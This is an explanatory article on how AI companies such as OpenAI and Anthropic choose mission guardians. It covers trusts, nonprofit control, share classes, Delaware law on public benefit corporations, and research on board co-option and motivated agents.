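# Choosing the leaders of an AI company for its mission rather than for profit

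## What it means to choose an AI company's leaders for its mission

Some artificial intelligence companies state a purpose other than making money and appoint people to protect it. The two best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both have raised billions of dollars from investors who expect a return, but at each company a body that the investors did not choose appoints most or all of the directors. At OpenAI this body is a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation, and at Anthropic it is a group of outside trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A mission guardian is a director or trustee in this position, who does not answer to investors in the ordinary way and whose task is to protect the company's public purpose.

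A guardian with the power to put the company's stated purpose before revenue may never use it, so much depends on who the guardians are. The relevant trait is mission alignment, the disposition to put that purpose ahead of profit when the two conflict and the choice is costly. Choices that give up little money reveal little about this trait. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

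### Boards, chief executives and their duties

A corporation's board of directors selects and oversees the senior managers, above all the chief executive, and they hire and manage everyone else. Directors usually work part-time and vote on large matters, such as a sale of the company. The chief executive decides most other matters, including what to build, how much computing power safety research gets, and when a product is ready. The chief executive can also know far more about the company's activities than the board does. OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened, according to the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. A board's strongest influence on daily conduct is therefore its power to choose and replace the chief executive.

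In an ordinary company, only the stockholders can elect the directors, remove them or sue them, and the company often pays directors partly in shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's explanation of its own structure, concludes from this that all the key mechanisms of accountability push directors toward the stockholders' financial interests.

Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the body they serve. What it requires depends on that body's legal form. In an ordinary corporation in Delaware, the state where most large American companies incorporate, directors may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as this also serves stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The duty is strictest when control of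 the company is for sale. Directors must then follow a process that could reasonably be expected to get the best price, a rule lawyers call Revlon. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, but he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty.

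The duty is looser in everyday business, because courts seldom second-guess a careful decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. Even ordinary directors can therefore give up some profit for the public good.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The governing statute, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, does not specify how to weigh these interests. Fried and Reiter point out that a board could count profit for 20% and the other two for 40% each. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the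 shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The statute expressly provides that directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so the public has no means of making directors protect it, although they are permitted to.

Until July 2026, no court had ruled on what such directors owe stockholders when control changes hands. In the first case, MPower Financing, a student lender short of cash, had accepted a rescue that could raise two existing lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%, at $2.25 a share against a valuation of $15.50 in 2021. Other stockholders sued, arguing that a committee of directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the suit, holding that the Revlon rule cannot govern directors who must balance three interests. The ruling helps directors who want to turn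 down money for the sake of a mission, but it is weaker evidence that anyone will check whether they serve the mission, because the plaintiffs challenged only the price. Cooley notes that MPower won without having to show that its directors had actually balanced the three interests.

A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes, and typically only fellow directors or the state attorney general can enforce them, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation usually balance stockholders' financial interests with its mission, but this one's charter requires them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Fried and Reiter report that the attorneys general of Delaware and California apparently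 insisted on this.

### Two missions that resist measurement

OpenAI's *Our structure* says the company's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Its Charter, an older statement of principles, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and adds, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." "Fiduciary duty" is a legal term, but the law provides no such duty to humanity, since humanity can neither elect OpenAI's directors nor sue them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, says the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

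In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares both with Google DeepMind's promise to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a conventional corporation. Companies with quite different structures can evidently make much the same promise, so outsiders can infer little from it alone about how any of them will behave.

Profit is easy to write into a contract because it comes in one unit, it covers a fixed period, and auditors check it. A company can also promise its chief executive more pay if the share price rises. But suppose a company has built a model that would speed up drug research and also help criminals break into computer systems. To decide whether releasing it benefits humanity, directors must weigh the benefits to patients against the harm to fraud victims, and the interests of people alive now against those of people later. They must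 also guess whether a rival will release something similar in two months anyway. Two honest directors could disagree, and they might never learn who was right, because nobody can see what would have followed from the other choice.

Fried and Reiter conclude that a company cannot offer guardians incentives to pursue a goal this open-ended. It could pay them for something countable, such as the number of safety tests a model passes, but that would reward passing tests rather than pursuing the goal. Delaware law does not solve this problem. It requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the board chooses both the objectives and the standards for measuring progress.

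The wording of a mission can also change. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the nonprofit's tax filings. From the first filing through the one for 2023, OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and in the filings for 2022 and 2023 it spoke of AI that "safely benefits humanity". The filing for 2024 has neither phrase. OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, thinks the boards will now be hard to hold accountable for safety. The charter's special rule on safety only partly answers his objection, because it refers directors to the mission for guidance and the mission no longer mentions safety.

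The principles that accompany the mission have also changed. The Charter lists broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. OpenAI (2026) keeps the mission in its public policy agenda of June 2026 but names five principles, beginning with democratization, empowerment and universal prosperity. Guardians exist because someone has to decide what the mission requires in a particular case.

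### Three beliefs behind the choice of guardians

Fried and Reiter, critics of these arrangements, trace them to three connected beliefs. One is that the company should serve society at large as well as its investors, employees and suppliers. Anthropic defends this belief by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction for people who never agreed to it, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory. Unlike customers and workers, the general public can't bargain with a company because it has no contract with it. The larger the externalities, the worse the ordinary arrangement serves the public, and Anthropic expects AI's externalities to be larger than any before and to arrive before the law is ready.

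The best-known opposing view is Milton Friedman's, that corporations should pursue only profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarizes a reply by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that governments cannot regulate away every harm and that some harms are cheaper to avoid than to repair. For example, leaving coal unburned costs less than cleaning the air afterwards.

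The next belief is that directors appointed by investors cannot be trusted to serve society, even if the investors are not callous. In Hart and Zingales's account, a bidder offers to buy a public company at a good price and raise its profits by making it "dirty". Each small shareholder might prefer a clean company but sells, knowing that one holding will hardly affect the result and feeling little responsibility for it. Directors who foresee this adopt the dirty strategy themselves to keep control. Many directors also believe, rightly or wrongly, that the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value. Hart and Zingales call the outcome "amoral drift", a kind of mission drift in which commercial aims gradually replace a public purpose without any open decision to abandon it.

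The takeover part of this account assumes scattered shareholders, so it fits Anthropic poorly. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, and no bidder could buy control without their consent. If the company drifts from its mission, the pressure will have to come from something other than the threat of a takeover.

The remaining belief, that chosen guardians can represent society, is the easiest of the three to challenge. An agent normally acts for a principal who can give instructions, reward good work and dismiss the agent for bad work. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals, answerable to nobody but themselves". Defenders don't have to show that a few trustees mirror the public's wishes, only that they would come closer to giving the public's interests their due weight than directors chosen by investors would. But guardians face no elections, receive no incentive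 pay and are unlikely to be sued, so little besides their own character and judgment guides them. Anthropic describes its year-long search for its first trustees in similar terms, saying it looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits.

### Four claims that must all hold

Someone could accept all three beliefs and still doubt that selection works. It works only if four further factual claims are also true.

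Choosing leaders for the mission requires suitable people who are willing to serve. Seats filled for years by people who understand AI and have no financial stake in the company would be evidence that such people can be found. Long vacancies, early departures, or a pool so small that one circle of acquaintances supplies every candidate would be evidence against it. The record at Anthropic is mixed. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter reported in 2025 that two of the five original trustees had left without being replaced. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four of the five seats were filled by October 2026, one of them by a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Eminent people are evidently willing to serve, but expertise without a financial interest is probably harder to find, since many of the people who know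 most about advanced AI work for a company that builds it.

The people choosing leaders must also be able to identify suitable candidates. Professing the mission is not evidence of suitability if every candidate does it. Better evidence would be that candidates who had earlier given up money or position for a principle went on to act differently in office from those who had not. If the two groups behaved alike under pressure, that would weaken the claim that suitable candidates can be identified. A leader's motives may be unclear even in hindsight. Fried and Reiter allow that the OpenAI directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 may not have acted for safety reasons, and remark that people's motives are "often hidden, sometimes even from themselves".

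Once chosen, guardians have to stay committed to the mission. They depend on managers for information, get to know them, and may come to share their views. A vote against a lucrative plan late in a guardian's term would be good evidence of lasting commitment, while a series of small concessions, each defensible but all in the same direction, would be evidence of the opposite. But a guardian may also side with revenue out of a sincere belief that it serves the mission. Anthropic argues that effective safety research needs the most advanced models, and that commercial success helps to pay for them. An observer who sees only the votes cannot tell whether a guardian has been persuaded or has given up, though reasons recorded at the time would help.

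Finally, the guardians' decisions must change what the company does. The clearest evidence of this would be a product that guardians delayed while a comparable rival went ahead with its own. A decision that staff and investors overturn within days, as happened with Altman's dismissal, is evidence against it. An unused veto is hard to interpret, because managers may be avoiding proposals they expect to lose, or the guardians may not be paying attention. Anthropic expects its trust to stay out of day-to-day business and focus mainly on long-range issues and extreme events, so most years would not test the trust's influence. A change at one company also does not necessarily benefit the public. Fried and Reiter expect rivals without guardians to rush into whatever profitable business a guarded company gives up.

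Selection works only if all four claims are true, so moderate confidence in each claim justifies less confidence that selection works. If each claim has an illustrative 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that selection works is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. This is a reason not to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the whole arrangement.

The ways of failing also differ in how much harm they can do. If commitment fades, the company becomes roughly an ordinary one with a reassuring label. If the selectors misjudge someone, they may have given great power to a person whom investors cannot easily remove.

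### Doing too little and doing too much

These failures correspond to two opposite fears. The more common one is that guardians will do too little, giving way to the company's need for new investment, its business partners and founders, and employees who hold shares. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter counts these employees among the "superstakeholders" because their wealth depends on future profits.

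Fried and Reiter accept that this could happen, but they also fear that guardians will do too much. Guardians who don't answer to investors and have no incentive tied to the mission may harm both the investors and the mission. Their two examples are OpenAI in 2023 and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which is a very small sample for estimating a risk. The two fears also call for opposite remedies. Anthropic's rules let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This limits the damage that reckless guardians could do but, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, makes conscientious ones more likely to do too little.

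## Deciding who appoints the directors

Directors have good reason to please whoever can replace them, so a company that wants its directors to protect its mission must first decide who will appoint them. Investors or founders could do it, or the sitting directors could choose their own successors. Outside trustees could also appoint them, as at Anthropic, or a nonprofit could, as at OpenAI, but someone has to appoint the trustees and the nonprofit's directors too, which raises the same problem.

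### Investors and parent companies

Investors lose their own money when managers are wasteful or dishonest, so they have a reason to watch the board and replace directors who do badly. They also agree more than most electorates do, since nearly all of them gain when the share price rises. A board they elect is unlikely to do too much for the mission but may well do too little, since a fund manager who invests pensioners' savings cannot easily give up returns to benefit strangers.

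DeepMind's history shows how hard it is to add independent oversight once an investor owns the whole company. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, it promised the founders an ethics board, but it never published the board's membership. The founders then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal form that nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year. The founders had some bargaining power because Google needed them and their researchers, but Google owned the shares, had paid for years of losses, and had no obligation to give up control. Founders who want someone other than the owner to appoint directors probably have to secure this before they sell.

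Anthropic's largest outside investors, Amazon with 14.6% of the company and Google with 13.4%, have no vote on general matters, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). But investors can influence the company in other ways. Several also supply it with chips or computing capacity, under contracts that determine when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay the rent. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus and described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, the directors may need the company to meet an investor's revenue target to get funding they were counting on, even though no investor elected them.

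### Founders

Founders can claim to know the mission best because they wrote it, and some committed to it before it could make them rich. If they control the votes, they can also reject a buyer. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. When Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, he refused.

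The same freedom lets a founder change the plan. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release its work in stages after all, partly because people need to see powerful AI to prepare for it. This may serve the mission better, but the company has published little about its governance, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had the power to disagree.

Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, is a more explicit case. The Information reported that year that Murati's vote counts for one more than the votes of all the other directors combined. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the others four. It would hardly matter who appointed those four or how carefully, because they could advise Murati but never overrule or dismiss her. This arrangement works well if the founder is committed to the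 mission, but nobody inside the company can correct a founder who isn't, or who stops being so.

Investors accept founder control more often than they used to. According to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes also beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, possibly because only founders of very promising companies can insist on such terms. The performance figures measure returns to shareholders, so they are not evidence that founders with secure control treat the public better.

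### Boards that choose their own successors

A self-perpetuating board, which chooses its own new members, does not depend on investors or a single founder. Many private universities and charitable foundations work this way, and some have kept to a purpose for generations after their founders died. Nobody can buy a seat, and the people choosing each new member know the institution and presumably care about it.

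The weakness of letting a group choose its own members is that no outsider can correct its mistakes. People tend to choose others like themselves, so a blind spot in the first group can last. Members who want to avoid conflict can also choose colleagues who want the same. And if they leave seats empty, there are no voters to object.

Outside trustees and nonprofit boards usually choose their own successors too, so they share these weaknesses, but each has an advantage. Trustees who do not sit on the company's board can replace a director without voting against a colleague, though they know less about the company than its directors do. A nonprofit has a legal duty to a charitable purpose, but if it owns a large part of the company, it is also tempted to favor profit, because a higher share price gives it more to spend on charity.

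### Anthropic's trust from 2021 to 2026

Anthropic had the idea for the Long-Term Benefit Trust almost from its founding. The company's first major investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic revised the legal design and looked for members, and in September 2023 it announced the trust and its first five trustees.

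Anthropic's board chose these five trustees, so the directors selected the people who would one day elect or remove them. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or could raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". It is hard to see how the company could have avoided this, since someone has to choose the first members of any such body, and investors or the government would have had their own interests.

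Zinner reports from the final prospectus that a majority of the sitting trustees appoints each later trustee, after giving advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. The committee can use this notice to argue against a candidate, but the notice doesn't give it a veto. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who stops paying attention, but a trustee who annoys the others may also be gone within a year. This is a drawback because the group may one day need a member willing to be unpopular.

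By October 2026 only one of the original five, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, was still a trustee. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the economist Ben Bernanke, who joined that summer; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's arrival five days before Anthropic published its prospectus. Three of the four trustees had joined through the trust's own procedure, so the board's original choice matters less than it did in 2023. The fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

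The trust's power over the company's board also grew in stages. It comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove a number of directors. Anthropic planned for this number to rise over time and as the company raised money, reaching a majority within four years. It said a gradual start would allow corrections to an experimental design. It also said a young company may work better with few people to consult, while checks matter more once its effects on society are larger. At the same time, it created a seat for a director elected by its newer investors, to give them a voice on the board.

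One of the funding milestones in an earlier version of the charter was $6 billion, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post by a forum user who obtained the document from the state of Delaware. The milestone counted from the date Anthropic's own board determined the company had reached it, so the directors had some control over the timetable for their own oversight. The post cites press figures that put the company's total funding at $13.7 billion by November 2024.

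The trustees were slow to use their rights to appoint directors. On April 14, 2026, they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced for the first time that the trust's appointees made up a majority of the board. Another appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned the next month, and his seat was still empty in late October. The trust therefore had a majority of the sitting directors for only a few weeks of its first three years. In an online discussion, Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elects a majority as promised.

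For most of this time, outsiders could not check the rules. Four days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and said its terms were undisclosed. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with the prospectus on October 26. The public had gone three years without the document it needed to judge how far to rely on the trust. Stock market rules, which exist to inform investors, led to the disclosure.

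### How an empty seat changes the count

The vacancy left the trust's appointees with three of the six filled seats, one short of a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous loops, describes the board as it stood in early October 2026. Holders of common stock elected two directors, the chief executive Dario Amodei and the president Daniela Amodei, who are siblings. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually own, elected Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors but had only three in place: Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell.

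Suppose the trust's directors want to delay a new model for further safety tests and the other three want to release it. With all the seats filled, the trust's directors win by four votes to three. With one trust seat empty, the vote is tied 3–3. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, who in this example has already voted for release, would decide the question. While the seat was empty, the trust's directors could not carry a motion on their own or block one that the chief executive supported.

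A motion to dismiss him is different, because his conflict of interest would prevent him from breaking a tie. But if he could still cast his ordinary vote, he would hardly need a tie-breaking vote, since a tied motion normally fails.

The example assumes that the trust's directors vote together and that the question reaches the board. Frazier had not seen any explicit rule in the prospectus that gives the board the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. The trustees could also have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat, as loops urged. They may have been choosing carefully. loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest, and people who understand AI companies well enough to oversee one often have such conflicts. Whatever the reason for the delay, the trust's majority depended on how quickly four or five part-time trustees could find a willing candidate.

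Anthropic adopted a new charter for its public offering in November 2026, and it is unclear whether that charter kept the chief executive's casting vote. If it did, he will again be able to break a tied board vote whenever one of the trust's four seats is vacant. Without the casting vote, a tied motion fails, so three trust directors could stop any plan that needs the board's approval but couldn't impose a delay that management opposed.

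### The founders' share and the employees' vote

The offering gave Anthropic's founders extra votes, which they had not had before. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported early on, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the company would do this to insulate them from outside shareholders. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that without such votes, the founders would have had only a limited say once the public could buy shares. As a result, the company has five classes of stock.

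| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
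| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the founders' single share is enough to win it. The trust elects the other four. This arrangement does not include the investors' own seat, which Anthropic created in 2023 to represent them "into the future". The prospectus warns buyers of Class A stock that their votes generally cannot affect the election of directors.

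The founders' share of the vote is far larger than their share of the company. According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies that the company has about 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own around a tenth of the company but hold just over half of the general vote. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and they can do so without losing control because the special share is separate from their other stock. This spares them the choice founders often face between giving away stock and keeping their influence. It also means they will keep their power as their financial stake shrinks, whether or not their judgment remains sound.

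The founders have to agree among themselves to use it. If a majority of them can't decide how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders, so ordinary investors could choose three directors. Dario Amodei would still have more than one founder's influence in that case, because two charities that own Anthropic stock have irrevocably given him their votes, Rijo reports. The special share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The founders can also choose to end it ten years after the offering. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against takeovers, because a buyer needs at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors.

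The trust's majority is qualified because one of its four directors is a "designated" director. If the trustees want to appoint someone to this seat, or remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can withhold its approval and send the decision to an employee vote. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, describes this arrangement, and Zinner confirms from the final prospectus that one of the four seats needs additional approval.

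So the trust can fill only three of the seven seats without anyone else's consent, one short of a majority. Suppose the trustees want the board to replace the chief executive, and the three directors elected by the founders' share are opposed. The trustees then need the votes of all four of their own directors. If the designated director hesitates, they can try to replace that person, but the committee can put the matter to the staff, who work for the chief executive. The staff may therefore decide the kind of dispute that the trust's majority exists to settle.

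Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic's shares, normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts any company in which one holder controls the election of most directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has that control. The company has used the exemption to seat an executive, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that decides when to contest the trust's choices.

There is still a reasonable case for the employees' vote. It limits the damage that a few trustees, whom no outsider elected, could do if they tried to seize or wreck the company. Many of the staff joined because of the mission and know more than any trustee about how the company behaves. But they own shares whose value a cautious board might reduce, and they may be loyal to the leaders who hired them. OpenAI's employees helped bring back Sam Altman after the board dismissed him in 2023, and Anthropic's rule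 gives its employees a formal role in a similar dispute. The voters are also all insiders, since an employee who joins a rival loses the voting stock. The rule therefore guards well against trustees who overreach, but it makes it harder for trustees to act when the staff and the founders make the same mistake.

### OpenAI's foundation and the two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. An earlier restructuring plan would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out charitable grants, with little say over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the restructuring. The nonprofit kept control in the version that OpenAI completed in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation,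 received 26% of its shares.

The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, not from that 26%. OpenAI calls this stock Class N, although Anthropic uses the same letter for shares with no vote. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the campaigner Bracy (2026) points out that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire financial stake and still choose the board. Bracy considers this a risk that investors should hear about, but it also helps the mission, at least on paper, because the Foundation could oversee OpenAI without keeping a large stake in its profits.

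A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. No seats are reserved for founders, investors or employees. This makes the Foundation stronger than Anthropic's trust, which elects four directors and can meet resistance over one of them. California also consented only on the condition that the Foundation keep operating as a genuine nonprofit under the state's charity law. This gives a public official a stake in the arrangement, though the conditions do not let either attorney general pick a director. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable outside supervisor.

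The memorandum also covers the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board. The committee can require changes to the company's safety procedures, and it has the unusually direct power to halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, work mainly through the directors they elect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

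Under OpenAI's procedures, however, an internal group of staff ordinarily assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, as chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. To change that decision, the committee has to notice a problem and step in. If its members are busy, poorly informed or reluctant to start a quarrel, the release goes ahead.

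The more serious weakness is that many of the Foundation's directors also serve on the company's board, as Stokel-Walker reports. The Foundation can dismiss every company director, so these people have the power to remove themselves. Suppose seven of the Foundation's nine directors also serve on the company's board. If those seven have just approved a risky release as company directors, only two people who had no part in the decision are left to question it. In such a case, the Foundation's directors would mostly be supervising themselves.

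Directors who sit on both boards learn about the company's plans directly, and a nonprofit whose directors never see the business could easily become ceremonial. But OpenAI could get most of this benefit from observers. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the 2025 terms protect the mission better than the earlier proposals did, but still worries that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

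OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees, who attends meetings of the OpenAI company's board as a non-voting observer. They can raise an alarm and ensure that someone in the room has no duty to the company's shareholders, but they can't outvote a larger number of directors who sit on both boards.

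Christiano's move between Anthropic's trust and the Foundation's board also suggests how few people both bodies consider suitable. Each body chooses its own new members. If they choose from the same small circle, they may share its blind spots, and their different legal structures will do little to correct them.

### Directors who arrive under the chief executive

Most directors of an ordinary American company count as independent under stock exchange rules, which mainly require that they have no job or significant business tie with it. They may still feel loyal to a chief executive who helped to choose them. *Co-opted Boards*, a 2014 paper by the economists Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, tested this. It defined co-option as the share of directors who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. In its sample of large listed American companies from 1996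 to 2010, co-option averaged a little under half.

As co-option rose, boards became less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. They paid the chief executive more, without tying the pay more closely to performance, and the companies invested more. The economists also counted the independent directors who had joined before the chief executive. If eight of the ten directors in the example met the stock exchange's independence test, but five of those eight joined after the chief executive, only three would count. Compared with the usual measure of independence, this stricter count better predicted how closely a board supervised its chief executive.

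These patterns could have an innocent explanation. A successful chief executive stays longer, so more directors join in that time, and the board has good reason for its trust. The economists allowed for how long the chief executive had served. They also used legal and stock exchange reforms in 2002 that forced some companies to add independent directors. The new directors counted as independent, but they had joined under the sitting chief executive. This makes the findings more convincing than a bare correlation, though less convincing than an experiment.

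Anthropic gets the highest possible score on this measure, 100%, because Dario Amodei has led the company since its founding in 2021 and no director predates him. But the measure uses a director's date of arrival as a stand-in for the chief executive's influence over the choice, and the purpose of the trust is to remove that influence. If the trustees find and select directors by themselves, a director who joined in 2026 may owe Amodei nothing, and the score is misleading. There is some doubt about whether they do, because the company's board chose the first trustees and a committee that includes the president can now contest one of their directors, though neither fact shows that the trustees defer to Amodei.

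OpenAI fits the study better. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 left the board when he returned, so their successors joined under a chief executive who had just survived an attempt to remove him. When the restructuring took effect, Altman also sat on the Foundation's board, which appoints the company's directors. He therefore belonged to the body that chooses his supervisors, a closer connection than the informal influence the economists had in mind.

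The study, however, measured only whether boards discipline chief executives who disappoint shareholders, not whether they are loyal to a mission. How strict a board is about returns or pay may not show how careful it is about safety. The finding that formal independence is a poor guide to how directors will behave probably still applies. For a director meant to guard the mission, it would be more useful to know who first suggested that person and whether the chief executive could have blocked the choice.

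## Testing candidates' motives before appointment

Anyone who chooses a mission guardian has to predict how that person will vote years later, when delaying a product might cost the company billions of dollars. Candidates can easily promise to put safety first, but nobody can check at the time whether they mean it. The decision that would test the promise may come long after they take office, or never, and the company cannot stage a real conflict between its mission and its revenue beforehand to see what a candidate does.

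The seat also offers influence over a powerful technology, which attracts both people who want to protect the public and people who simply like having influence. They will sound much the same in an interview. Some will be wrong about themselves, since few people know how they would act under a pressure they have never felt.

### Why motives matter more when nobody can pay for results

A simple economic model shows how much depends on the choice. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, the economists Besley and Ghatak consider an employer who hires a worker for a project that will either succeed or fail. The worker's effort, e, is the probability of success, so it lies between 0 and 1. The unpleasantness of effort is e²/2, so each extra bit of effort adds more than the last. The employer cannot observe effort and can only offer a bonus, b, for success. Some workers also value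 success for its own sake, by an amount θ.

The worker's expected gain from effort e is e(b + θ) − e²/2, where b is the bonus and θ is the value the worker places on the mission. This is largest when e = b + θ, so the worker chooses that level of effort.

Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer, the worker values the mission at θ, and the worker has no better job to go to. The employer's best bonus is then half the difference between the two values, (0.6 − θ)/2. A worker who cares only about money (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3, and the project has a 30% chance of success. If the worker values the mission at 0.2, the best bonus falls to 0.2, but the chance of success rises to 40%.

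An ordinary employer therefore benefits from motivated workers but doesn't need them, because it can get the same effort from others by paying them more. But a company can't pay its guardians for benefiting humanity, so b is zero and effort equals θ. A guardian who doesn't value the mission will do nothing for it beyond what the law and a concern for reputation require.

However, the model does not help anyone find such people, because Besley and Ghatak assume that the motives of everyone involved are "perfectly observable". They mention mission drift as a reason to have a board of trustees that safeguards the mission, but the trustees' motives are no easier to observe.

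They also allow for workers who care about different missions. In their example, a school's curriculum can be religious or secular, and teachers who are devoted to one kind of education work less hard at a school that provides the other. Similarly, one director of an AI company might believe that its mission is to spread the benefits of AI quickly, and another that it is to avoid a catastrophe. Neither cares about money, so a test of selflessness would not distinguish them, but they would vote differently on a risky release.

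### Experiments with pay and recruitment

Employers who cannot see candidates' motives might design the job so that only committed people want it. Low pay is the obvious way, and many charities and governments have relied on it. Economists have tested the idea in several countries by varying the advertisements for jobs that serve the public and studying who applied.

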